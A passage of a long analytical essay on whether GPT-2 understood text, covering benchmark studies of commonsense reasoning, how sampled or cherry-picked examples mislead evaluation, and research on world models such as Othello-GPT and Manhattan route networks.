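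| Whether something is never, rarely, sometimes, often or always true, such as chickens having horns | 20% | 22% | 14% | 91% |
| Which of three people is the oldest | 33% | 33% | 29% | 100% |

RoBERTa compared ages between 15 and 105 almost perfectly but failed badly outside that range. When the sentence gave years of birth instead, it was right 76% of the time, so it had learned that someone born in 1980 is older than someone born in 2000. But when the researchers replaced the years with small numbers that looked like ages, accuracy fell to 12%, because its answers followed the numbers rather than the wording. This resembles the weakness Marcus had described in *The Algebraic Mind*. A rule that applies to any value of a variable would work on both 24 and 1980, but what RoBERTa had learned worked only on the usual values.

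The programs were also bad at combining facts. Talmor and colleagues taught them the individual facts, then trained them on questions that combined those facts, such as when John Lennon's band first formed. None beat a simple baseline that got 54% right. On half of the eight tasks, every program did poorly compared with the controls.

Even so, the study contains some of the best evidence against Marcus. BERT scored no better than chance on questions about ages, while RoBERTa got 98%. RoBERTa had more text and better training, but no extra built-in structure. Talmor and colleagues concluded that, with the right data and optimisation, predicting text can teach a program skills people wouldn't expect. They also cautioned that a failure doesn't prove a skill is missing, since the wording of the question may be at fault.

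*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tested whether programs could work out family relationships from short stories. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The program has to combine these three relationships to work out that Brett is Jim's grandfather, which the story never states.

The researchers generated family trees by computer, and crowd workers turned the facts into ordinary sentences. Each program then trained on 10,000 to 15,000 stories. For the test, the researchers kept back a fifth of the wordings and a tenth of the possible combinations of relationships. On stories that required two or three facts, BERT got 37% right, and a version with an extra trainable component got 67%. A graph network got 100%, but the researchers gave it the relationships as a diagram, so it didn't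 have to read the stories.

This result gives Marcus only limited support. The winning graph network used a structured representation, but it is also a neural network, and it learned the rules of kinship from examples. When the researchers used the same wordings in training and testing, the programs that read text did about as well as the graph network, even on new combinations of relationships. So those programs were much better at combining facts than at reading unfamiliar sentences, which was their main weakness.

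The graph network also had a weakness. After it trained on plain stories, its accuracy fell to 24% when Sinha and colleagues tested it on stories with true but unnecessary facts that gave a second route to the answer. The improved BERT still got 66%. When the graph network trained on stories with such facts, its accuracy rose back to 98%.

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) later gave all four sizes of GPT-2 the six tasks in the table. GPT-2 can't look at the words after a gap, so the researchers calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each possible answer and counted the most probable version as its answer. GPT-2 did little better than guessing on the tasks about opposites, frequency and the oldest of three people. On opposites, the four sizes scored 53.3%, 52.8%, 59.0% and 60.6%, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers tried four other ways of putting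 the question, and the best result was 61.4%.

This supports Marcus's claim about GPT-2 better than either study he cited. Lialin and colleagues also found no clear improvement with size on the other three tasks, which conflicts with the steady gains that Radford and colleagues had reported. On most of the tasks, the second-largest GPT-2 did at least as well as the largest. But Lialin and colleagues warned that a trend across four models is only anecdotal, and in another family of models, T5, accuracy did rise with size on most of the tasks.

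They also found that most of the models they tested became perfect or nearly perfect at picking out the oldest of three people after training on examples of that task. The networks' design apparently allowed them to learn this skill, at least, but predicting ordinary text hadn't taught it to them.

### From the mistakes to the verdict

In his conclusion in The Gradient, Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis and wrote that "so far it has failed". He argued roughly that GPT-2 began with almost nothing built in and had enormous amounts of text and computing power, so if experience were nearly enough for intelligence, it ought to understand what it reads. He takes its mistakes to show that it doesn't, and concludes that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

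Marcus's inference from GPT-2's mistakes to a lack of understanding relied on his view that understanding consists in interpreting what has happened, with prediction as only one component. He attributed people's impression that GPT-2 understands to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords and that people credited with understanding. But a program that gets a fifth of such questions right may have learned something relevant. Marcus's evidence supports his description of GPT-2's knowledge as "superficial and unreliable" better than his stronger claim that any appearance of genuine understanding is an illusion.

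It's also doubtful that GPT-2 is the kind of learner Locke had in mind. Marcus himself defined empiricism as the view that intelligence comes from sensory experience and interaction with the world, and GPT-2 had neither. In a footnote, he dismissed as absurd the complaint that it's unfair to expect understanding from text without images. His example was a six-word story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, that advertises baby shoes nobody has worn and that readers understand without pictures.

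But those readers have seen babies and shoes. The story shows that someone who already knows the world can understand a text without illustrations, but it leaves open whether anyone could learn about the world from text alone. GPT-2's mistakes are therefore better evidence against learning from text alone than against empiricism in general.

Marcus also assumed that the experiment had gone far enough to be informative. He wrote that empiricism had enjoyed "every advantage in the world". Yet OpenAI published GPT-2 while further training was still reducing its error, and the model could have been made larger than 1.5 billion parameters. His "so far" allows for this, so a larger program could reopen the question. In 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

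Even if no larger program would have done better, the cause could still be a training task that rewards plausible words, or people's tendency not to write down what is obvious. To show that missing inborn structure was responsible, an experimenter would want a second system that had such structure, learned from the same text and answered the same questions correctly. Marcus didn't present one. The Next Web reported that he favoured a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic reasoning that would form a mental model of a situation from the information it received, but this was a proposal. The graph network in the kinship study comes closest, but its designers gave it facts that were already organised.

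Nativism is also a theory about people, and a machine might fail for reasons that don't apply to children or succeed in a way that no child could. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus later addressed a separate question, whether language models are good models of human language. He opened with Chomsky's remark that nobody could go to a physics conference and present "Anything goes" as a theory. The complaint seems to be that a system flexible enough to learn any pattern can't explain why human languages have the patterns they do. If so, the complaint would apply even to a language model that made no mistakes.

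Marcus judged thought vectors more mildly. He wrote that GPT-2 didn't look like great news for them, because its vectors could predict what category of word comes next but didn't embody thoughts reliably enough to be useful. This shortcoming supports symbols only if a network of vectors can't be carrying out symbolic operations in disguised form. Marcus had argued in 2001 that some neural networks do carry out such operations.

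### Grammar that nobody built in

A blogger who had admired *The Algebraic Mind* as a teenager turned this argument against Marcus. The blogger's essay appeared in 2019, before the one in The Gradient, and replied to Marcus's criticism that September that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, which is how the meaning of a complex sentence depends on the meanings of its parts.

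In the book, Marcus had surveyed 21 neural networks that modelled the English past tense. The most successful ones came closest to combining a rule, such as adding "-ed" to any verb, with a memory for exceptions. Marcus inferred that a network can implement rules even if its designers didn't intend it to. He thought researchers should ask which features of a successful network make it work.

The blogger asked why nobody was raising this question about GPT-2. It makes verbs agree with their subjects, inflects irregular verbs correctly and combines many clauses into long sentences. No program in 2001 could do anything comparable. If people can't write like that without compositionality, GPT-2 must have it, even if its design suggests otherwise. If GPT-2 doesn't have it, fluent writing requires much less than linguists had supposed. The blogger argued that linguists would learn something important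 about language either way, and that Marcus was too busy with GPT-2's errors to notice.

The argument works better for grammar than for meaning. GPT-2 never connects the word "trophy" with a trophy, and its sentence about the trophies is fluent even though the total is wrong. A reader made a similar objection, noting that GPT-2's output showed little grasp of how many legs a dog has. The blogger agreed that a language model can't show how words relate to things, but replied that this has nothing to do with compositionality in particular. It also wouldn't be true of every deep learning system, since some write captions for pictures.

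GPT-2's grammar, however, is a problem for nativists. Marcus gave Chomsky's syntactic trees as an example of what GPT-2 lacked, yet he found its sentences almost always grammatical. A learner evidently doesn't have to start with trees to write grammatical English. Nativists can reasonably answer that GPT-2 was trained on far more language than any child hears, so children may still need some innate knowledge of grammar. But this answer changes their claim from one about what language requires to one about how people learn it from so little.

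GPT-2's grammar may also differ from a child's. The blogger gave GPT-2 the wug test, in which children show they know the rule for plurals by applying it to an invented word. The results were inconclusive.

Marcus partly conceded the point about grammar. In the last sentence of his essay, he called GPT-2 "a triumph for empiricism" as well as a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. The two descriptions are consistent if GPT-2 succeeded at producing fluent text but failed to understand it. But then the experiment's result was mixed, and his statement that it had failed describes only part of that result.

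Reassessing the argument about a year later, the blogger still thought that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that linguists were neglecting it. But the blogger no longer thought that the transformer's design was specially suited to language, because OpenAI had since published research suggesting that older kinds of network might do as well with much more data and computing power, and that transformers also work well on images, video and mathematics. The blogger also admitted exaggerating how closely transformers resembled what Marcus had called for in 2001. Marcus had wanted designers to build in knowledge of how language works, and the transformer's designers had not done so.

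These corrections support Marcus's description of GPT-2 as close to a blank slate, but they also make its grammar harder for a nativist to explain. In 2019 someone could have argued that the transformer succeeded because its architecture happened to suit language, much as Chomsky thinks a child's brain does. But if the transformer is a general-purpose learner, GPT-2 must have learned its grammar almost entirely from the text.

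## Whether short hand-written prompts were a fair test

Alexander and Marcus relied mostly on single completions that somebody had chosen to show. OpenAI's researchers picked the passages Alexander discussed, and Marcus wrote the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Either choice could mislead a reader about what GPT-2 usually did.

### One completion or a hundred

Suppose a prompt describes two trophies on a table and then adds another, and a model gives "three" a probability of 0.40 as the total and no other word more than 0.25. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word, would always print "three". But a website that sampled from all the probabilities would print something else in 60% of runs.

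Someone who sees a single "five" can't tell this model, which gives the correct answer "three" a probability of 0.4, from a much worse one that gives it only 0.05. The worse model is only about 1.6 times as likely to give one wrong answer, but about ten times as likely to give five in a row (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, against 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). To estimate the probability of "three" to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester would need nearly a hundred runs of the same prompt. Marcus printed one completion for most of his prompts and two or three for the others.

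GPT-2's real probabilities could be just as spread out. Radford and colleagues listed the 30 answers GPT-2 was most confident of in their test of factual questions. It gave "Neil Armstrong" 66.8% for the first steps on the moon and "the Tiber" 48.6% for the river associated with Rome. With sampling, more than half of its answers to the Rome question would have been something other than "the Tiber", though some might have named the right river in different words. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-2 gave "Charles Darwin" 83.4% when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but 45.7% when asked who proposed evolution in 1859.

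Sampling can't explain some of the other wrong answers on the list. GPT-2 assigned a 59.2% probability to "California" as the largest American state by land mass, and 51.5% to "Janet Yellen", a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints the chair. Both answers had more than half the probability, so greedy decoding would have produced them too.

### Scoring fixed answers

Researchers can avoid sampling by checking which answer on a fixed list the model gives the highest probability, as Talmor and colleagues did with BERT. In the invented example, the model would be right every time under this method.

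Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", the program has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing and more than 92% for people. Only one item appeared in the training text alongside something that gave away the answer, so memorisation explains very little of the score. On a test that offered ten choices for a noun missing from a children's book, GPT-2 got 93.3%, close to the human score of 96%.

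Those scores are far above the 4.1% that GPT-2 got on factual questions, when it had to write the answers itself. Much of the gap comes from the fixed list of options rather than from noise, because the list removes nearly all the wrong answers a program might give. A program choosing between a trophy and a suitcase, for example, can't reply "Coptic Arabic". Scoring options measures whether the right answer is more probable than a few chosen alternatives, while sampling measures how probable it is among everything the program could write.

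GPT-2 scored 20.6% on Marcus's pilot benchmark. If Marcus marked sampled answers, that score estimates the average probability GPT-2 gave to the right ones. A model could score about 20% and still rank the right answer first on every question, as long as it spread the other 80% across many wrong answers. This is the most generous reading of the score, but the later study by Lialin and colleagues makes it hard to believe, because GPT-2 did badly on several of its tasks without any sampling.

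### What the variation shows

In The Gradient, Marcus wrote that GPT-2's answers "vary wildly" from one trial to the next on essentially every question he had examined, and he blamed this on its lack of a clear sense of what concepts mean. This is a good reply to the complaint about noise, because anyone who had followed what happened to the trophies would give "three" nearly all the probability. The invented model ranks "three" first but gives too much probability to other answers, which the prompt rules out.

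Variation among completions is a bad sign only when the prompt settles the answer. Radford and colleagues printed six unselected completions of a passage from a baking blog, which breaks off at "you can get 3 shorter 8-inch layers out of this". All six begin with the word "recipe", but then one goes on to frosting, another lists the ingredients for meringue cookies, and a third ends up mentioning a card with kittens on it. A human blogger could have gone in most of these directions, so the differences aren't evidence that GPT-2 failed to follow the passage. But the agreement on "recipe" suggests that GPT-2 could give a word a fairly high probability when it was the only sensible next word, and it should have done the same with the answer to the trophies prompt.

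GPT-2's probabilities reflect what people write, so some of its uncertainty may have been about what kind of page it was continuing. Marcus's prompt about cookies led to "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling", which reads like a garbled recipe. One of his prompts about A, B and C produced a blank to fill in, as in a quiz, followed by the remark that it "can also become a huge hit". A person asked such a question knows that somebody wants the answer. GPT-2 had only a sentence or two of context, whereas the researchers had given it 384 tokens of the baking blog.

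### LeCun's objection

Marcus wrote in The Gradient that LeCun had blamed the counting mistakes on a quirk of numbers. It is plausible that numbers are a special case, because almost any number is grammatical after "the total number is", so a program that relies on grammar and familiar phrases has little to help it choose one. LeCun's other point, that nobody had trained the network on numbers, is too broad an explanation. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-2 to translate or summarize either, and it impressed people because it could do a little of both.

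Marcus's later prompts about animals, objects and places required no arithmetic. GPT-2 still failed more often than not on those that named the right answer, so LeCun's explanation was too narrow. But the invented model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 would also fail more often than not, so the new prompts did not resolve the problem of sampling.

Marcus tried a second website, run by Hugging Face, which displayed three continuations at a time, and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that a fault in one website caused the mistakes.

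LeCun later became a prominent critic of language models. Marcus complained in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that the press credited LeCun with a view Marcus had been arguing since his Twitter challenges of 2019. LeCun could have objected to the counting prompts without expecting text prediction to lead to general intelligence.

### Showing that a program can, and that it can't

One prompt that works reliably is enough to show that GPT-2 can do something, but a tester who wants to show that it can't has to rule out every prompt that might have worked. A blog post about writing fiction with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3 (2020), argued that failure at a task proves only that the prompt didn't work. The post compared four slightly different prompts, each run five times, to show how much the quality of the resulting story openings could change.

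*GPT 3*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes how common mistakes in writing prompts can hide an ability. According to the essay, splitting text into tokens can do the same, because it needlessly damages GPT-3's performance on a variety of tasks. GPT-2 used the same kind of encoding, but this probably doesn't explain its mistake about the trophies, because "two" and "three" are common enough words to be single tokens.

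A defender of a language model could use this argument to dismiss any negative result by blaming the wording of the prompt. Testers can make that excuse less convincing by trying several wordings. Lialin and colleagues did this for their question about opposites, and the results did not improve much.

Blaming the prompt's wording also answers only the claim that GPT-2 lacked an ability altogether. Marcus had better support for his claim that its knowledge was unreliable, and a program that needs special wording to add one trophy to two is unreliable. Successes need checking too, because a program can get an answer right by luck or from memory, and a tester who keeps adjusting a prompt can end up putting the answer into it.

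### How the impressive passages were chosen

OpenAI printed the number of tries above each of the eight passages in its announcement:

| Passage | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material in Cincinnati | 1 |
| Report on GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli's battle | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Homework essay on the Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
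| Acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| Rant against recycling | 25 |

The eight passages therefore came from 70 completions. The researchers had also chosen which prompts to feature. In a footnote, they admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", though they thought the passages weren't too unrepresentative. The number of tries doesn't show how many other prompts they tested and left out. Still, the table is fairly favorable to Alexander because the Tolkien battle, the more informative of his two examples, was a first try, although the Civil War essay was chosen from five.

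If only one completion in ten is as good as the unicorn story, ten tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one that good. The story is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-2 usually wrote, but much better evidence of what it could write. Choosing one completion from ten is equivalent to making about 3.3 yes-or-no decisions (log₂ 10), far too few to determine the order of the words in a story several hundred words long.

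The Economist was less open about its selection. Tom Standage's mock interview with GPT-2 introduced the answers as "unedited". Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* (2020), an article hostile to the interview, quotes Standage's separate post from December 2019, in which he explained that he had picked "the most coherent, interesting or amusing of the five responses in each case". He called the answers unedited because he hadn't altered their text. He also wrote that GPT-2 didn't understand anything and was no better at predicting the future than a Magic 8-Ball.

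This agrees with Marcus's statement that The Economist discarded four answers for every one it printed. Marcus was partly right to conclude that the coherence came from the reporter and not from GPT-2. If each answer had a one-in-five chance of being relevant, a set of five would include at least one relevant answer about two-thirds of the time. Standage's choices could therefore explain why the answers fitted the questions so well, but not why the sentences within each answer made sense, since he didn't write them.

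Marcus had also selected his examples. In The Gradient, he didn't report how many prompts he had tried or how many times he had run each one. A program that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten runs. Marcus did print some of GPT-2's successes, and he tried to replace anecdotes with a benchmark score. But the choice of test items became an issue again with GPT-3.

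The GPT-2 technical paper contained fairer evidence than the examples either side favoured. Radford and colleagues took random passages that GPT-2 hadn't seen in training and printed its continuations without selecting among them. One passage was a history of soldiers in the American Civil War. GPT-2 continued the story of a deserter with "Sentenced to be shot for desertion, he remained on active duty." It then introduced a captain born in 1829 "during the Revolution", whom it later promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank. The prose sounds like military history but the events make no sense, so GPT-2's fluency and its contradictions both appeared even when nobody had picked the examples.

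### Fluency and the inattentive reader

Marcus had blamed the enthusiasm for GPT-2 on the ELIZA effect. ELIZA matched keywords, responding to the word "wife" with a question about relationships. Marcus thought GPT-2 understood human relationships no more deeply than ELIZA did and just had a larger database.

The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of a program, but it can't show that the program understands nothing, because people would have the same impressions of one that did understand. It also has no bearing on the Winograd score, which doesn't depend on impressions. Changing only "large" to "small" in the sentence about the suitcase changes what "it" refers to, so matching keywords wouldn't help ELIZA much.

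In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin examined how readers miss GPT-2's mistakes. OpenAI's showcase passages all seemed normal to her when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed errors such as scientists rebuilding Kennedy's brain with tissue from his chest, and a human brain measuring one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong in the passages even when asked to look for flaws.

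The unselected samples fooled Constantin too when the subject bored her. She read one about Spanish history with interest and found it obviously absurd, but one about video games, which she didn't care about, looked unobjectionable. Her evidence was only her own reading and a few anecdotes, but it gives reason to doubt inferring how much GPT-2 understands from how natural its prose sounds.

Constantin's argument also lowers the human standard for judging GPT-2. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that the typical student learns mostly which words go together, and usually gets an exam question wrong when those associations suggest the wrong answer. Hanson called talk of this kind "babbling", and thought it made up much of polite conversation and punditry. Constantin had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most of them failed to solve a simple maths problem.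 If people often write and talk from such associations, GPT-2's incoherence leaves it closer to ordinary human performance than a comparison with careful writing would suggest.

The technical paper reports that Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the factual questions under the same conditions as GPT-2. He got 14 right, but claimed 17 because he felt he should have known the other three. GPT-2's 4.1% is still low compared with his score, but it looks much less dismal than it does compared with a perfect score.

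A commenter on *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* objected that Hanson's students may babble in technical subjects because a deeper understanding isn't worth the effort to them, and that most people still have a unified model of the world. Inattention is also temporary, since someone who misses the unicorns' extra horns can go back and find them. Constantin's lower standard therefore helps GPT-2 most when its writing is compared with a dull student essay or a press release. It helps little on Marcus's prompts, because even a distracted person can add one trophy to two.

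## Whether predicting text well requires a model of the world

A world model is an internal representation of things, places, events and causes that a person or program can update and reason from. Alexander thought a program would build at least a crude one because it helps with predicting text. Marcus thought GPT-2 made its mistakes because it lacked one. In 2019 both men drew their examples from GPT-2's output, but researchers have since examined the insides of networks that learned by prediction alone.

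### Perfect prediction and the ordinary kind

In a March 2019 lecture on GPT-2 at the Computer History Museum in California, Sutskever said that if such a machine had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Seabrook (2019) quoted the remark in *The Next Word*, his October article for The New Yorker, and asked Sutskever about it. Sutskever replied that he had used "understanding" informally. He said that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and that if it doesn't predict well enough, its understanding will be incomplete.

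Marcus answered in The Gradient that comprehending text means interpreting it. He accepted that people predict as they read, and that they process "blue" faster after "the sky is" because they half expect it. But they also understand words they didn't expect. Shakespeare's audience was probably a little surprised when he compared the subject of Sonnet 18 to a summer's day, and they understood him anyway.

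Taken literally, these claims don't conflict. Sutskever said that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding, and the sonnet is an example of people understanding without predicting perfectly. Surprising word choices are also compatible with perfect prediction. Nobody can know for certain which comparison a poet will choose, so the best a predictor can do is give every possible next word its correct probability, and sometimes an improbable word comes next.

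Marcus's trophy prompt is more relevant. He wrote that predicting a number will come next isn't the same as inferring what has happened on the table. Sutskever could agree and say that GPT-2 wrote "five" because its understanding was incomplete. They disagree about what happens as predictions improve. Sutskever expected understanding to improve too, whereas Marcus wrote that tracking objects and events over time was outside GPT-2's scope.

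The psycholinguist Steven Pinker made a similar objection when Seabrook sent him some of GPT-2's prose. He wrote that speaking turns a meaning and an intention into a string of words, and that comprehension does the reverse. He contrasted this with a running monologue that merely sounds like English. The latter phrase fairly describes what OpenAI trained GPT-2 to produce, but it leaves open what a network might have to compute internally to produce such text well.

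*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) proves a version of Sutskever's claim for very simple worlds. These worlds have a finite number of states, and fixed rules determine which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads, as in many board games and street maps. A program that always treats exactly the legal next moves as possible can generate exactly the sequences the world allows. In this sense, perfect prediction of the next move recovers all the rules.

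Nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less than perfect prediction does. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. GPT-2 was a long way from perfect prediction, so the proof doesn't show that it had a model of the world.

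### What one correct word is worth

A network will learn to keep count of trophies only if that lowers its average penalty in training. Suppose a model gives "three" a probability of 0.2 in Marcus's sentence, and that learning to track objects would raise this to 0.9. Measured in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the penalty on that word would fall from −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 to −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15, a saving of about 2.2 bits. If one word in 10,000 depends on tracking objects in this way, the saving averaged over all the words is

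2.2 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0002 bits per word.

Now suppose that a regularity of grammar saves only a tenth of a bit, but on one word in ten. That averages 0.01 bits per word, nearly 50 times as much. A network with limited size and training time will probably learn the grammar long before it learns to count.

These figures are invented, but they would explain why GPT-2 was much better at style than at facts. For Seabrook's article, OpenAI gave the full model extra training on The New Yorker's nonfiction, then had it continue a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-2 imitated the magazine's rhythm so well that Seabrook at first overlooked the tiny cow and the puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Rhythm affects nearly every sentence the magazine prints, while very few sentences depend on any particular fact about where gravy is found.

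A weak incentive can still matter over enough text. At roughly six characters a word, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contained nearly 7 billion words, so a word like "three" in the trophy sentence would have come up almost 700,000 times. Tracking also helps with much more than totals, since stories depend on who is in the room, who has the key and which man "he" refers to. Once a network has learned the common regularities, it can improve only by learning rarer ones, and many of those concern what is happening in the text.

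That supports Sutskever's graded claim but leaves a large gap, because training rewards the right word regardless of how the network arrived at it. A network could learn that "two", "add another" and "total" are usually followed by "three" without representing a table or any trophies.

### Lookup tables and a five-year-old

In a June 2022 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to state this worry on Marcus's behalf. On this view, even a GPT with enough data to answer every reasoning problem would be doing "something like a giant lookup table", and nobody should be especially impressed. A lookup table, which stores every question alongside its answer, would satisfy the proof about perfect prediction because that proof concerns only what a program outputs.

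A program can't predict ordinary text from a literal lookup table, because there are too many possible passages. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each step, there would be 10²⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens. A program that handles new passages must therefore generalise. It could do this with a world model, or with a large collection of rules of thumb that each cover some of the cases.

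The blogger whose 2019 essay called modelling transitive, writing as Philosophy Bear (2022), discussed the lookup table in connection with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following instructions. Philosophy Bear thought the example got much of its force from the assumption that the room works by lookup, and that people might be readier to say the room understood Chinese if it answered by forming a model of the situation. Searle wouldn't have accepted this, because he meant his argument to cover any program. For the dispute over GPT-2, though, it helps to separate whether a program has a model of the situation from whether it understands, because researchers can test for a model but nobody knows how to test for any further understanding.

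Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that world models come in degrees. He thought people have them only in the way they have utility functions, the formulas economists use to describe consistent preferences, and that human thought is a messy collection of patterns that approximates the formal ideal when it is working well. He suspected that shallow pattern-matching gives way to deeper kinds as a brain or network gets more capacity, with world-modelling among the deepest. He put his confidence in this picture at close to 50-50.

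Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Alexander asked whether this child had a world model, given that five-year-olds aren't missing any part of the brain that adults have.

This comparison is worth very little as a measurement. It involved one child, and if there were 30 questions, for example, a ten-point gap would be only three answers. The questions also weren't a neutral sample, because Marcus had been looking for weaknesses in GPT. A child can miss a question because she doesn't know a word or has never been in the situation it describes, while GPT-3 was trained on far more text than she had read, so the two can get similar scores while making quite different mistakes.

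Alexander's argument doesn't really depend on the scores. If a five-year-old has a world model and still gets some of these questions wrong, then wrong answers alone can't prove that a world model is missing. But this is no reason to think that GPT-3 had one.

His other human examples help his case less. He quoted interviews in which the psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. One man said he had never seen German villages, but that a large city should have camels. When Luria pressed him, he suggested that if it was only a village, there was probably no room for them. The man wouldn't reason from Luria's premise, yet he clearly had a good model of camels and villages. This suggests that Marcus's logic prompts about Springfield were a poor test for world models. It also makes the peasant an odd comparison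 for GPT-2, which had trouble tracking the location of clothes left at the dry cleaners.

### A game board inside a network

Board games make the question easier to test, because researchers know exactly what a correct world model would contain. Philosophy Bear noticed this after Alexander wrote about a version of GPT-2 that played chess from written moves alone. The rules of chess had in effect become the grammar of chess notation. It was unclear whether GPT-2 was keeping track of the board or had just memorised common openings.

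*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, but a transcript lists only the squares where players put them. Predicting a legal move from the transcript is a little like working out the number of trophies from the sentence.

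The researchers trained a small GPT-type network, which they called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary was 60 squares, and it was given no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error rate was 0.02%.

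Li and colleagues then used probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on an untrained network were wrong on at least 25%, so the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves on its own.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output changed for one square. If the network used this internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, its predictions differed from the correct set by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have memorised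 the legal moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that it used a representation of the board to predict moves.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board at first seemed complicated, because simple linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes work if they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

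*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar features of the board, and the researchers could match those features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The original finding evidently didn't depend on using one particular small network.

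Othello-GPT is still a favourable case for Alexander, because the board has only 64 squares, every word in the training data is a move, and nearly everything the network needs to learn affects which moves are legal. If a GPT-style network can build a world model from sequences alone, Marcus can't rule out such models on principle. But in text about people and trophies, keeping track of any particular thing improves prediction far less.

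### Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues tested how coherent such models are, using routes through Manhattan based on taxi rides. Their networks received a starting point and a destination, then predicted a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Two of the three networks had the same architecture as the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. The third, trained on exact shortest routes, was smaller.

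The researchers used two new tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations for two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether it allows different continuations for routes that reach different places. The table shows how often the networks got these right, along with their results on older tests and the share of journeys they completed legally when random detours replaced some of their chosen turns.

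| Routes used for training | First choice is a legal turn | Probe finds location | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart (recall) | Legal journeys, 1% detours | Legal journeys, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

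The first two networks scored very well on the older tests. Without detours, the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But replacing one turn in a hundred with a detour made nearly a third of its journeys fail, as you would expect from a driver who had learned many routes but not the map.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors alone don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

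That network nevertheless coped well with random detours. It completed 97% of its journeys legally when the researchers replaced about half its turns, and 74% when they replaced about three-quarters, so an incoherent map evidently doesn't have to cause failures in practice. The type of training data seems to matter a great deal, and the researchers found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on the new tests and kept playing after detours, whereas the version trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed immediately after detours.

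This is a difficulty for Alexander's argument, because ordinary writing resembles championship games more than random ones. People write for a purpose and leave out what is obvious, so their text covers some situations repeatedly and others rarely. However, the sets of random routes and games were also much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

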